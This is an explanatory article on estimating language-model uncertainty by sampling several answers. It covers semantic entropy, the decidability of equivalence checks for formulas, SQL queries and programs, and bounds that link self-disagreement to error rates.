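# Sampling-based uncertainty when the equivalence of outputs can and cannot be checked

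## What is a sampling-based uncertainty estimate?

A sampling-based uncertainty estimate is a number that measures how much a language model's answers vary when it answers the same prompt several times. The model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the computer usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution that the model computes. Two runs on the same question can therefore end in different answers. The estimated uncertainty is low when almost every run ends in the same answer and high when the answers vary widely. Developers use these estimates to flag answers that may be wrong and to decide when a system should decline to answer.

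The estimate depends on which outputs count as the same answer. Two sentences can mean the same thing while sharing almost no words, so the method needs an *equivalence check*, which is any procedure for deciding whether two outputs count as the same answer. Some formal outputs, such as formulas in certain logics, can be checked exactly. For ordinary prose, a second model usually compares the outputs, and it can make mistakes. The rest of the method is the same in both cases.

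### The procedure

Suppose we run a model ten times on the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", each time with a new random seed and no access to the other runs. The model outputs "Canberra" twice, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" twice, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once.

The next step is to apply the equivalence check to pairs of sampled outputs and group those it treats as equivalent. Each group is called a *class*. The ten samples fall into classes of 6, 3 and 1.

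What remains is to boil the class sizes down to one number. Write $n$ for the number of samples and $n_c$ for the number that fall in class $c$. The simplest summary is the *largest-class share*, the fraction of samples in the biggest class:

$$\text{largest-class share} = \max_c \frac{n_c}{n} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6$$

It serves as a confidence score, so higher means more certain. The other common summary is *semantic entropy*, the entropy of the distribution of answers over classes of meaning. Estimated from counts, it is

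$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n} \ln \frac{n_c}{n}$$

For classes of 6, 3 and 1, the three terms are about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and they add up to 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Higher entropy means less certainty. It ranges from 0 when all ten answers are identical to $\ln 10$, about 2.30, when all ten are different.

Two sets of samples can have the same largest-class share but different entropies, because the share doesn't depend on how the samples outside the largest class are divided. Ten samples split 6 and 4 have a share of 0.6, as do ten samples split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, but the entropy is 0.67 nats for the first split and 1.23 nats for the second.

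Both depend on how the check groups the outputs. If it had compared the raw text character by character, the six Canberra answers would have fallen into three classes of 2, "Sydney" would have been the largest class with a share of 0.3, and the entropy would have risen to 1.56 nats. This error, where outputs with the same meaning land in different classes, is a *false split*. The opposite error, where outputs with different meanings land in one class, is a *false merge*. A crude check that accepted "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the same answer would produce classes of 9 and 1, a share of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.33 nats, and the model would look confident to the user.

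### Why not read the probabilities directly?

Sampling can be useful even though the model already computes probabilities, because those probabilities apply to exact strings. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so a different wording of the same answer has its own probability.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, because the wordings of one answer compete for a fixed total of probability. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and "whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option. A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", an equally good answer that isn't listed, which leaves little for "whirlpool bath". They also asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. It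 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

Splitting probability between different wordings of the same answer also distorts entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) illustrate this in *Semantic Uncertainty* with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats, which reflects real uncertainty about the answer. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings is 0.33 because Paris now has 0.9 of the probability. Length also distorts entropy. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another factor below one, so a full sentence is far less probable than a one-word reply with the same content. Researchers often correct for this by averaging log-probabilities over the length of the answer.

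Sampling estimates the probability of an answer by counting each sampled wording of it as a vote for the same class. This avoids having to list every possible wording and add up the probabilities, which nobody can do. Sampling also works on commercial models whose providers do not expose token probabilities.

### From voting to semantic entropy

Voting over samples began as a way to raise accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 such outputs per question, and kept the most frequent final answer regardless of the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The answers came from fixed sets, such as numbers or multiple-choice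 letters, so they were trivial to compare. They noted that using the method on open text would require some test of whether two answers agree.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues found that the percentage of samples that agree with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they proposed it as an uncertainty estimate. This percentage is the largest-class share. By the time of *Mirror-Consistency* (2024), it was the most common way to turn repeated samples into a confidence score.

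Kuhn and colleagues supplied a test for whether open-text answers are equivalent and introduced semantic entropy. The test uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Two answers match if each entails the other in the context of the question. When a 30-billion-parameter model answered each trivia question ten times, its answers fell into an average of 3.89 classes of matching answers for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right.

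Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) brought the method to a wide audience with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They used it to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with the random seed. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities when they ran their experiments, so they also introduced the count-based formula above and found that it performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

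The two papers use different probability-based formulas. The 2023 estimator averages $-\log p$ over the classes found, counting each class once, while the 2024 estimator weights each class by its probability. Class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.34 under the first and 0.90 under the second, so raw values from the two are not directly comparable.

### When pairwise comparisons yield classes

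Comparing outputs two at a time sorts them into classes only if the check is an equivalence relation. This means the check is reflexive (every output matches itself), symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A), and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). Every output then belongs to exactly one class.

A check that runs two programs and compares what they print fails reflexivity on a program that prints a random number, because two runs of that program can print different numbers. Entailment is tested in both directions to ensure symmetry, since "Canberra, an inland city" entails "a city" but the reverse does not hold.

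Transitivity is the property that fails most easily. Suppose a check treats two numbers as the same answer when they differ by at most 1, and the samples are 10, 11 and 12. The check matches 10 with 11 and 11 with 12, but not 10 with 12. The usual clustering procedure compares each new output with only one member of each existing class, a shortcut that Farquhar and colleagues justify by transitivity. If the samples arrive in the order 10, 11, 12, the procedure produces two classes and an entropy of 0.64 nats. If 11 comes first, it produces one class and an entropy of zero. Some methods avoid classes for this reason. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of these methods that drops transitivity, treats outputs as points in a network with links of varying strength, and measures spread from the shape of the network.

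### What the number estimates

Behind the counts stands a definite quantity. For a prompt $x$ and a class $c$, it is the total probability that the model assigns to all the strings $s$ in the class:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

The fraction $n_c/n$ is a Monte Carlo (random-sampling) estimate of this sum. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) interprets majority voting the same way. So the largest-class share and semantic entropy both describe how the model's probability is spread over classes.

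That quantity depends on the sampling settings. Temperature, which controls how random the draws are, changes the spread even when the model stays the same. At temperature zero, every run takes the most probable token at each step, so all samples are identical and the share is 1 on every question, whether or not the answer is correct. Kuhn and colleagues found that an intermediate temperature of 0.5 worked best for telling right answers from wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but excluded the least likely tokens at each step.

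Estimates from ten samples are also imprecise. A share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15, and both summaries tend to overstate certainty. The largest-class share does so because the same samples are used to pick the largest class and to measure its share. If a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, the largest-class share in ten samples averages 0.62. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) includes a variant that avoids this by using half of its 50 samples to pick the class and the other half to measure its share.

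Entropy errs in the same direction, because a small sample misses rare classes. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, adapt a method from ecologists, who use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many they missed. In the 6-3-1 example, one of the ten samples is the only member of its class, and a standard ecological correction raises the entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues tested their own refinement on five models, treating the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. On biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error of a ten-sample estimate from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8.

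Drawing more samples removes these errors, but it does not turn the number into the probability that the answer is right. If the two labels in the example are swapped, so that six samples are "Sydney" and three are "Canberra", the share is still 0.6 and the entropy still 0.90 nats, but the leading answer is now wrong. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that agreement "measures how strongly the model favors its answer and empirically tracks correctness". Experiments have to establish that it tracks correctness for each model and task. Wang and colleagues gave a reason to expect this, which is that different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. When mistakes lead to the same answer, the method cannot detect them.

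### The same answer, or the right one?

An equivalence check tests whether two outputs are the same, while a correctness check tests whether one output is right. A correctness check therefore needs a reference answer, a full test suite or a specification from outside the model. The two checks are easy to confuse, partly because the same tool can do both. A model that compares two sampled answers with each other can also compare one of them with an answer key.

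Experiments use both checks, at different stages. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) computes the agreement score from the sampled answers alone, and only then uses the answer key to evaluate that score.

Outside an experiment, there is usually no answer key. A user who asks for a program typically has a sentence describing it and perhaps two or three test cases. Someone who queries a company's database does not know the right result. It is still meaningful to ask whether two candidate programs behave alike, or whether two queries return the same rows, and a computer can sometimes settle this without any information about what the user wanted. This makes the approach appealing, but also limits it, since two programs can agree on every input and both do the wrong thing.

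### Judging the score

Three ideas recur in experiments on such scores: AUROC, calibration and abstention.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a confidence score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. For example, if a model answers four questions, its two correct answers might have largest-class shares of 0.9 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher share in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ties count as half, and they are common because with ten samples the share can change only in steps of 0.1. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over strings.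 The difference is a fair measure of how much grouping by meaning helps on free text.

A score is calibrated if its values match the rate at which the leading answer is right. For example, if the largest-class share is 0.6 on each of 100 questions, the score is calibrated at that level when the leading answer is right on 60 of them, and overconfident when it is right on 40. Calibration and ranking are independent. Halving every share in the four-question example changes the values that calibration depends on but leaves the AUROC at 0.75. Conversely, Liang and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy has no calibration error but is useless for ranking.

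Some models are calibrated without being trained for it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments with 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models, which had only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The proposed explanation is that pretraining should already have corrected miscalibration that is easy to fix. If a model put 70% of its probability on classes of answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could lower its training loss by moving some of that probability elsewhere. This requires the model to be able to predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will divide among classes. Long reasoning removes that condition, and reinforcement learning optimises something other than the pretraining loss. Consistent with this, many instruction-tuned models were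 miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step on GSM8K were underconfident, because their leading answer was almost always right but held only a weak plurality. The formal part of the argument holds for any rule that sorts outputs into classes, and a model may be calibrated under one equivalence check but not under another.

A system can use the score to abstain, declining to answer when confidence is below a threshold. With no threshold, the model in the four-question example is right half the time. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers three questions and gets two right, and with a threshold of 0.8, it answers one and gets it right. Accuracy rises, but coverage, the share of questions answered, falls. The gain in accuracy depends on how well the score ranks the high-confidence answers, which are the ones the system still gives. *When LLMs Agree, Are They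 Right?* (2026) found that many such answers were wrong on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave highly consistent answers, and those with an agreement of 0.8 or more were wrong 48% of the time.

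## Where can equivalence be decided?

Mistakes in the equivalence check affect every score described so far. Formal outputs such as formulas, queries and programs are attractive because the rules of their language give them exact meanings, but a computer still may not be able to determine whether two of them mean the same thing. A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, and equivalence is provably undecidable for many formal languages. Whether it is decidable depends on what the language can express, and a small addition to the language can change that.

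### Languages with a complete algorithm

Propositional formulas combine true-or-false statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Two formulas are equivalent if they have the same truth value for every assignment of true and false to their variables, so we can decide equivalence by comparing their truth tables. "If it rains, the match is off" and "it doesn't rain or the match is off" agree in all four rows. "If the match is off, it rains" is not equivalent to them, because it is false when the day is dry and the match is off, while they are true.

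The truth table of a propositional formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ rows, which is over a billion for 30 variables. Solvers usually avoid writing out the whole table, but deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is coNP-complete, and no known method is fast on every pair. A single row where the formulas differ is enough to verify quickly that they are not equivalent.

Equivalence can be decided for regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, `(ab)*a` and `a(ba)*`, where the star means "repeat any number of times", both match a, aba, ababa and so on. An algorithm turns each pattern into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one character at a time, and searches for a string that one machine accepts and the other rejects. The search always ends because the two machines have only finitely many combinations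 of states. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with a modest amount of memory, but the known algorithms can take exponential time. These results apply to textbook regular expressions, and many programming languages add features that go beyond them. Equivalence is undecidable for context-free grammars, the next standard class of string descriptions.

Linear temporal logic describes how a system behaves over time, using operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). "There is never an error" can be written as G ¬error or ¬F error, which are equivalent. G F on and F G on also look similar, but they are not equivalent. A light that blinks forever satisfies G F on, because it always comes on again, but violates F G on, because it never stays on. An algorithm can decide whether two formulas are equivalent by testing whether any infinite sequence of events satisfies one and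 violates the other. This problem is also PSPACE-complete.

Linear integer arithmetic allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, along with "for all" and "there exists". The formulas $x > 3$ and $x \ge 4$ are equivalent in it, though they would not be if $x$ could be 3.5. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that the version for natural numbers is decidable. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin later showed that any algorithm for it needs at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. The extreme running time comes from nesting "for all" and "there exists", and in practice solvers handle many formulas that contain neither. If the language also allows multiplying one variable by another, the problem becomes undecidable.

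### First-order logic and programs

First-order logic uses "for all" and "there exists" to make statements about objects and their relations, so it can distinguish "everyone loves someone" from "there is someone whom everyone loves". Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order formula, whether it is true in all structures (a structure is a collection of objects with their relations). Equivalence is therefore undecidable, because a formula is true in all structures exactly when it is equivalent to something trivially true, such as "Ann is Ann". Many individual pairs are easy to check, though, and some restricted versions of the logic are decidable, including the one whose predicates describe only single objects ("x is a cat").

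No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide which programs have it. Doing the same thing as a given program Q is one such property.

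The proof is short when Q is a program that squares numbers. For any program $a$ and input $i$, we can write a program $t$ that takes a number $n$, runs $a$ on $i$, ignores the result, and then returns $n \times n$. If $a$ halts on $i$, then $t$ squares numbers. If $a$ runs forever, $t$ never returns anything. An algorithm that could always decide whether $t$ is equivalent to Q could therefore also decide whether $a$ halts on $i$. This is the halting problem, which is undecidable.

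### Database queries

Query equivalence is decidable for some parts of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, but not for others. The simple core of SQL consists of *conjunctive queries*, which join tables, keep the rows that satisfy a list of equalities connected by "and", and return some of the columns. They have no "or", negation or totals.

Suppose query A returns the customers who placed an order. Query B joins the order table to itself and returns the customers with two orders, which may be the same order. If we ignore duplicate rows (*set semantics*), A and B are equivalent. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed in 1977 how to decide equivalence for queries of this kind. One query's results always include the other's exactly when we can map the variables of the first to those of the second so that every condition in the first becomes a condition in the second. For example,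 both orders in B map to the single order in A. Testing both directions decides equivalence. The problem is NP-complete, but this is tolerable because queries are short.

SQL keeps duplicates unless the query uses DISTINCT. Without it, a customer with two orders appears twice in the result of A and four times in the result of B, once for each pair of orders, so the queries differ. *Equivalence of SQL Queries in Presence of Embedded Dependencies* (2008) states that under this *bag semantics*, two conjunctive queries are equivalent only if they are identical up to renaming variables. When the stored tables contain no duplicate rows, the same test applies after deleting any condition that exactly repeats another.

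One-way containment, which requires that one query always return at least as many copies of each row as the other, is harder to decide than equivalence. *Attacking Diophantus* (Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero, 2026) reports that after more than thirty years of work, nobody knows whether containment is decidable for conjunctive queries with duplicates. For slightly richer queries, such as those with inequalities, it is undecidable. The paper proves it decidable for a new class, in which the contained query's joins are restricted. Free-text methods usually check equivalence by testing entailment in both directions. No general method is known for doing the same with containment for conjunctive queries with duplicates, even though their equivalence is decidable.

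Equivalence is undecidable for full SQL. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine whether a first-order statement is true in some finite structure. With negation, we can turn any first-order statement into a query that returns a row when the statement is true of the database and nothing otherwise. The statement is false in every database exactly when this query is equivalent to one that always returns nothing. An algorithm for SQL equivalence would therefore decide the question Trakhtenbrot proved undecidable.

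### What a computer can still confirm

A computer can sometimes confirm one answer to an undecidable question. For example, it can confirm that two first-order formulas are equivalent when they are. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every first-order formula that is true in all structures has a finite proof, so a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find one showing the equivalence. If the formulas are not equivalent, the program may search forever.

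A small structure is sometimes enough to show that two statements are not equivalent. If two people each love only themselves, "everyone loves someone" is true and "there is someone whom everyone loves" is false. Other differences appear only in infinite structures. One statement might say that everyone has someone taller than them, that nobody is taller than themselves, and that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. An infinite sequence of ever taller people satisfies this statement, but no finite group does, because somebody in it must be tallest. The statement is therefore not equivalent to a contradiction, but no finite example can show this.

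If two database queries are not equivalent, a program can eventually prove it, because databases are finite. The program lists databases in order of size and runs both queries on each until the results differ. No procedure can confirm equivalence for every equivalent pair in full SQL, because running it alongside this search would decide every case, which is impossible. The same holds for programs that always terminate, where one input on which their outputs differ proves that they are not equivalent. If the programs may run forever, no general procedure can confirm either equivalence or non-equivalence, because a program that has not finished yet may still finish later.

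A system that groups sampled outputs must still choose whether to group a pair when it can't determine whether the two are equivalent. If it uses a prover and finds no proof within the time limit, it would naturally keep the outputs apart, which risks false splits. With tests, it would by default group outputs that show no difference, which risks false merges. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) describes the same two approaches among practical SQL tools, which either prove equivalence for a limited part of the language or search for a counterexample.

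### Substitutes and their errors

The table gives the direction in which five practical checks can err. It assumes that programs are deterministic and finish in time.

| Check | Is "same" reliable? | Is "different" reliable? | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search with a time limit | Yes | No, a proof may exist | False split |
| Bounded verification | Only up to the size limit | Yes | False merge |
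| Running on test inputs | Only on those inputs | Yes | False merge |
| Comparing complete symbolic traces | Yes | No, the results may still agree | False split |
| Asking a model | No | No | Either |

Bounded verification either proves that two programs or queries agree on all inputs up to a fixed size or finds an input on which they differ. The checker VeriEQL (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this for SQL, and *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) extends it. Whatever the limit, a pair that passes may still differ on a larger input. According to *Few Rows Tell Them Apart*, a fifth of the query pairs that passed the bounded check in one of VeriEQL's test suites are inequivalent, and two of those pairs differ only on databases of more than a thousand rows.

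For some queries, a large enough limit removes the doubt. Suppose one query lists the distinct names of VIP customers, while another lists each name once for every VIP customer who has it. The queries agree on every table with one row. If $N$ VIP customers share a name, the first query returns it once and the second returns it $N$ times, so two rows are enough to separate them. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* generalises this to conjunctive queries that mix DISTINCT with ordinary duplicates. If two such queries differ at all, they differ on a database with at most

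$$2^w\,|Q|$$

rows, where $|Q|$ is the number of table references in the query and $w$ is the number of columns it reads whose different values add copies to the result. In the VIP example both are 1, so the bound is two rows.

In the proof, the $j$-th variable that adds copies takes $N_j$ different values, so the number of copies is a polynomial in $N_1, N_2, \ldots, N_m$. If two inequivalent queries return the same distinct rows, one polynomial contains the term $N_1 N_2 \cdots N_m$ and the other does not. A theorem from algebra implies that the two polynomials differ at some point where every $N_j$ is 1 or 2. Searching up to the bound therefore decides equivalence. Full SQL has no such computable bound, because equivalence of full SQL queries is undecidable.

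A symbolic trace records the states a program passes through when it runs on symbols instead of particular values. Two programs that pass through the same states for every input give the same results, but programs can also give the same results while passing through different states. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, object to trace comparison for this reason. If one correct solution uses a loop and another uses recursion, their traces differ, and the correct answer's share of the samples is split between them. Traces that stop at a fixed depth can also miss later differences and cause false merges.

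### How often random tests miss a difference

Suppose that two programs give different outputs on a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, measured by how often the test generator draws them. One random input misses the difference with probability $1-\delta$. If the inputs are independent, we multiply these probabilities, so the chance that all $m$ inputs miss it is

$$(1-\delta)^m$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $m = 300$, the chance of a miss is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. With $\delta = 0.001$ and the same 300 tests, it is 74%. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about $3/\delta$ tests.

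If two programs differ on 1% of inputs, 300 tests have about a 5% chance of missing the difference. Ten samples form 45 pairs, so if the programs in every pair differ this much, 300 tests will miss about 2.2 of the 45 differences on average. Running about 680 tests reduces the chance of missing any of them to at most 5%.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe use this formula to justify grouping programs by their test results. They argue that most real defects, including off-by-one errors, affect a sizeable part of the input space, so a few hundred tests should expose them. This is plausible for a loop that always runs once too often, but it fails when one program checks `x < 10` and another checks `x <= 10`, because the two differ only when x is 10. If the generator draws whole numbers evenly from one to a million, $\delta$ is one in a million, and 300 tests miss the difference 99.97% of the time. Empty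 lists, leap days and tied scores are also rare inputs, so random tests can easily miss differences that appear only there.

Since $\delta$ depends on the generator, choosing inputs at the boundaries can make a rare difference easy to find. Ravuri and Amarasinghe ask a language model to write the test inputs, and a model may well include the value 10. But a model's inputs may not be independent or cover the whole input space, so the formula no longer gives a firm guarantee. If the model overlooks the same edge case every time, more tests will not reveal a difference there.

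### How errors change the entropy

False merges can only lower the entropy of a sample, and false splits can only raise it. To see why, suppose that two classes hold fractions $p$ and $q$ of the samples, and a faulty check merges them into one class with fraction $p+q$. The other classes stay the same, so the entropy falls by

$$-p\ln p - q\ln q + (p+q)\ln(p+q) = p\ln\frac{p+q}{p} + q\ln\frac{p+q}{q}$$

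Both fractions inside the logarithms on the right are greater than 1, so merging two classes always lowers the entropy. Splitting them again raises it by the same amount. In the earlier example with classes of 6, 3 and 1, merging the two smaller classes lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.67 nats, while the largest-class share stays at 0.6. A merge can only raise this share or leave it unchanged, and a split can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

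A system with both a prover and a search for counterexamples can compute a range for the entropy. It gets the upper bound by grouping only the outputs it has proven equivalent, and the lower bound by grouping all outputs that no counterexample separates. If the only doubt in the 6-3-1 example is whether the two smaller classes are equivalent, the entropy of the sample lies between 0.67 and 0.90 nats.

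Tests and bounded verification tend to make a model look more certain than it is. Small samples also understate entropy on average, so the two errors add up. False splits raise the entropy estimate, which counteracts the small-sample error, and the result can be too high or too low. A judge that makes both false merges and false splits gives no bound on the entropy, and its mistakes can cancel. If four samples form the true classes {a, b} and {c, d}, and the judge groups them as {a, c} and {b, d}, the entropy is correct although both classes are wrong.

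The direction of the error on each question is not enough to determine its effect on AUROC. False merges lower the entropy, which will damage the ranking if they occur mostly on wrong answers but may improve it if they occur mostly on right ones.

### Consistent classes

The argument about entropy requires classes that come from a transitive check. Testing each pair of programs on its own fresh inputs does not guarantee transitivity. Suppose the samples are a program that returns $|x|$ and two copies of a program that returns $x$. The system tests the first copy against $|x|$ on the input 5, finds no difference, and puts the two in one class with $|x|$ as its representative. It then tests the second copy against $|x|$ on the input −5, finds a difference, and opens a new class, so the two identical copies end up in different classes.

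Ravuri and Amarasinghe run every program on the same list of inputs and record its outputs in order. Two programs belong to the same class only if these output vectors match exactly. On the inputs 5 and −5, a program that computes $|x|$ gives (5, 5), while two programs that compute $x$ both give (5, −5), so only those two share a class. This relation between programs is transitive because equality of vectors is transitive. A truth table is the ideal output vector because it covers every possible input.

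If a counterexample search runs on each pair separately, a system can restore consistency by adding each counterexample to the shared list and rerunning all the programs. If a prover proves that A equals B and B equals C but runs out of time on A and C, the system can safely put all three in the same class, since the two proofs establish the third equivalence. Joining test results in this way is risky, because one missed difference can merge two large classes.

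Timeouts can also make exact comparison unreliable for real programs. A system has to stop a program that runs too long, and it often records "timeout" as the output. If a slow program would have returned the same result as a fast one, the two will have different vectors, which is a false split. Two slow programs that would have returned different results both get "timeout", which can cause a false merge. The vectors can also change with how busy the computer is.

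Fixing the random seed makes a program that uses random numbers repeatable, but two correct programs for shuffling a list can still use the same numbers differently and produce different orders. Some tasks without randomness, such as finding a route through a maze, also have several correct answers. Ravuri and Amarasinghe exclude these tasks by assuming that each input has a single correct output.

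Computers usually store decimal numbers in floating-point form, which has limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. An exact comparison therefore treats two programs as different when they differ only in the order of addition. Accepting small differences fixes this but makes equivalence no longer transitive, as with 10, 11 and 12 earlier. Rounding every output before comparing restores transitivity, but it still separates close numbers on either side of a rounding boundary. To two decimal places, 0.1249999 becomes 0.12 and 0.1250001 becomes 0.13.

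## What does disagreement prove about error?

If two programs return different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one of the programs is wrong. We can draw this conclusion without knowing the right output. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn it into a lower bound on how often a model's programs are wrong. (An oracle, in software testing, is anything that can tell whether an output is correct, such as a reference program.)

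### The incoherence inequality

*Incoherence* is the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a sampled input. Write $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ for the programs, $X$ for an input drawn by the test generator, and $f^*$ for the correct function. The incoherence $I$ and the error $E$ are

$$I = P(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)), \qquad E = P(\Pi_1(X) \neq f^*(X))$$

and the theorem states that

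$$I \le 2E$$

If both programs return $f^*(X)$, their outputs are the same, so the outputs can differ only if at least one program is wrong on $X$. Each program is wrong with probability $E$, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the two, $2E$. An incoherence of 0.3 therefore means that at least 15% of runs give a wrong output.

The proof assumes that each input has a single correct output. If a task accepts the items of a list in any order, two correct programs can differ on almost every input, so the incoherence can be close to 1 while the error is zero. Valentin and colleagues' claim that the method never produces false positives depends on their assumption that each task has one deterministic correct function. Tasks that accept several outputs are a minority in some benchmarks. Ravuri and Amarasinghe set aside 7 of 219 programming problems for this reason.

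The first step also requires the check to be transitive. The earlier check, which accepts numbers that differ by at most 1, is not. If the correct output is 11, programs that return 10 and 12 both match it but don't match each other, so their disagreement does not prove that either is wrong.

$E$ is the error of a randomly sampled program, which may differ from the error of the answer a system returns. In the Canberra example, four of the ten samples were wrong, but a system that returned the most common answer would have been right. Disagreement shows that the model sometimes fails at a task, but not which of its programs are wrong.

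### A sharper bound for whole functions

The same argument works if we compare whole functions, counting two programs as different when they give different outputs on at least one input. This can greatly change the rate of disagreement. If a model writes `x < 10` half the time and `x <= 10` the other half, two samples are different functions with probability 0.5, but on a whole number drawn uniformly from one to a million, their outputs differ with probability one in two million.

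For whole functions, all correct programs belong to one class, which has probability $1-E$. Two samples both land in it with probability $(1-E)^2$, and then they agree. Disagreement can use up at most the remaining probability:

$$I \le 1-(1-E)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \ge 1-\sqrt{1-I}$$

If we treat the sample shares of the classes of 6, 3 and 1 as the true probabilities, two draws land in the same class with probability $0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$, so the disagreement is 0.54. The error is then at least $1-\sqrt{0.46}$, or about 0.32. The simpler inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.27.

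The full list of class probabilities gives a still better bound. The correct programs make up at most one class, so the error is at least one minus the probability of the largest class, which is 0.4 here. Incoherence is useful when a system compares programs in pairs and never sorts them into classes.

The sharper form also holds for outputs on sampled inputs. At each input $x$ with error $e_x$, the disagreement is at most $1-(1-e_x)^2$. This bound is concave in $e_x$ (it bends downwards), so its average over inputs is at most its value at the average error.

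In *Co-Validation* (2004), Madani, Pennock and Flake proved a version of this idea for classifiers with two labels. They trained pairs of classifiers on separate data and measured how often the two differed on unlabelled examples. With two labels, two wrong classifiers must agree, so if each has probability $e_x$ of being wrong on example $x$, they disagree with probability $2e_x(1-e_x)$. Averaging over examples gives $I \le 2E(1-E)$, where $I$ is the average disagreement and $E$ is the average error. If the classifiers differ on 42% of examples, their average error lies between 30% and 70%. When wrong answers can take many forms, the same 42% guarantees only that the average error is at least about 24%.

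### Why agreement gives no such guarantee

Incoherence does not give an upper bound on error. A model that always writes the same wrong program has an incoherence of 0 and an error of 1. Madani and colleagues give the equivalent example of a learner that always outputs a constant.

No formula that uses only the class sizes can determine the error, because the sizes don't show which class is correct. When ten answers split into classes of 6, 3 and 1, the disagreement is always 0.54, but the error is 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on which class is correct, and 1 if none is.

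Low disagreement does narrow the possibilities. Let $W$ be the probability that two samples are both wrong and fall in the same class. Then

$$I = 1-(1-E)^2-W$$

and $W$ lies between 0, when wrong programs never match, and $E^2$, when they all match. With whole functions and an incoherence of 0.1, this leaves two options: the error is about 5%, or it is at least 94.7%. A model that rarely disagrees with itself is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong on that task, and some outside evidence has to decide between the two.

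Programs that agree on every sampled input can all be right on some inputs and all wrong on others. If they all handle positive numbers correctly but agree on a wrong output for each negative one, their incoherence is zero and their error equals the share of negative inputs. The average error of tasks with no disagreement can therefore be any number from 0 to 1.

The error rate does not determine the disagreement either. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, consider 20 responses, eight of them correct. A vote among nine responses drawn from the 20 is right 20.5% of the time when all twelve wrong responses agree, and 97.8% of the time when they are all different. If the 20 responses are treated as the model's whole distribution, the disagreement is 0.48 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. At this error rate, voting is more accurate when disagreement is higher, because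 the wrong responses are spread over more answers.

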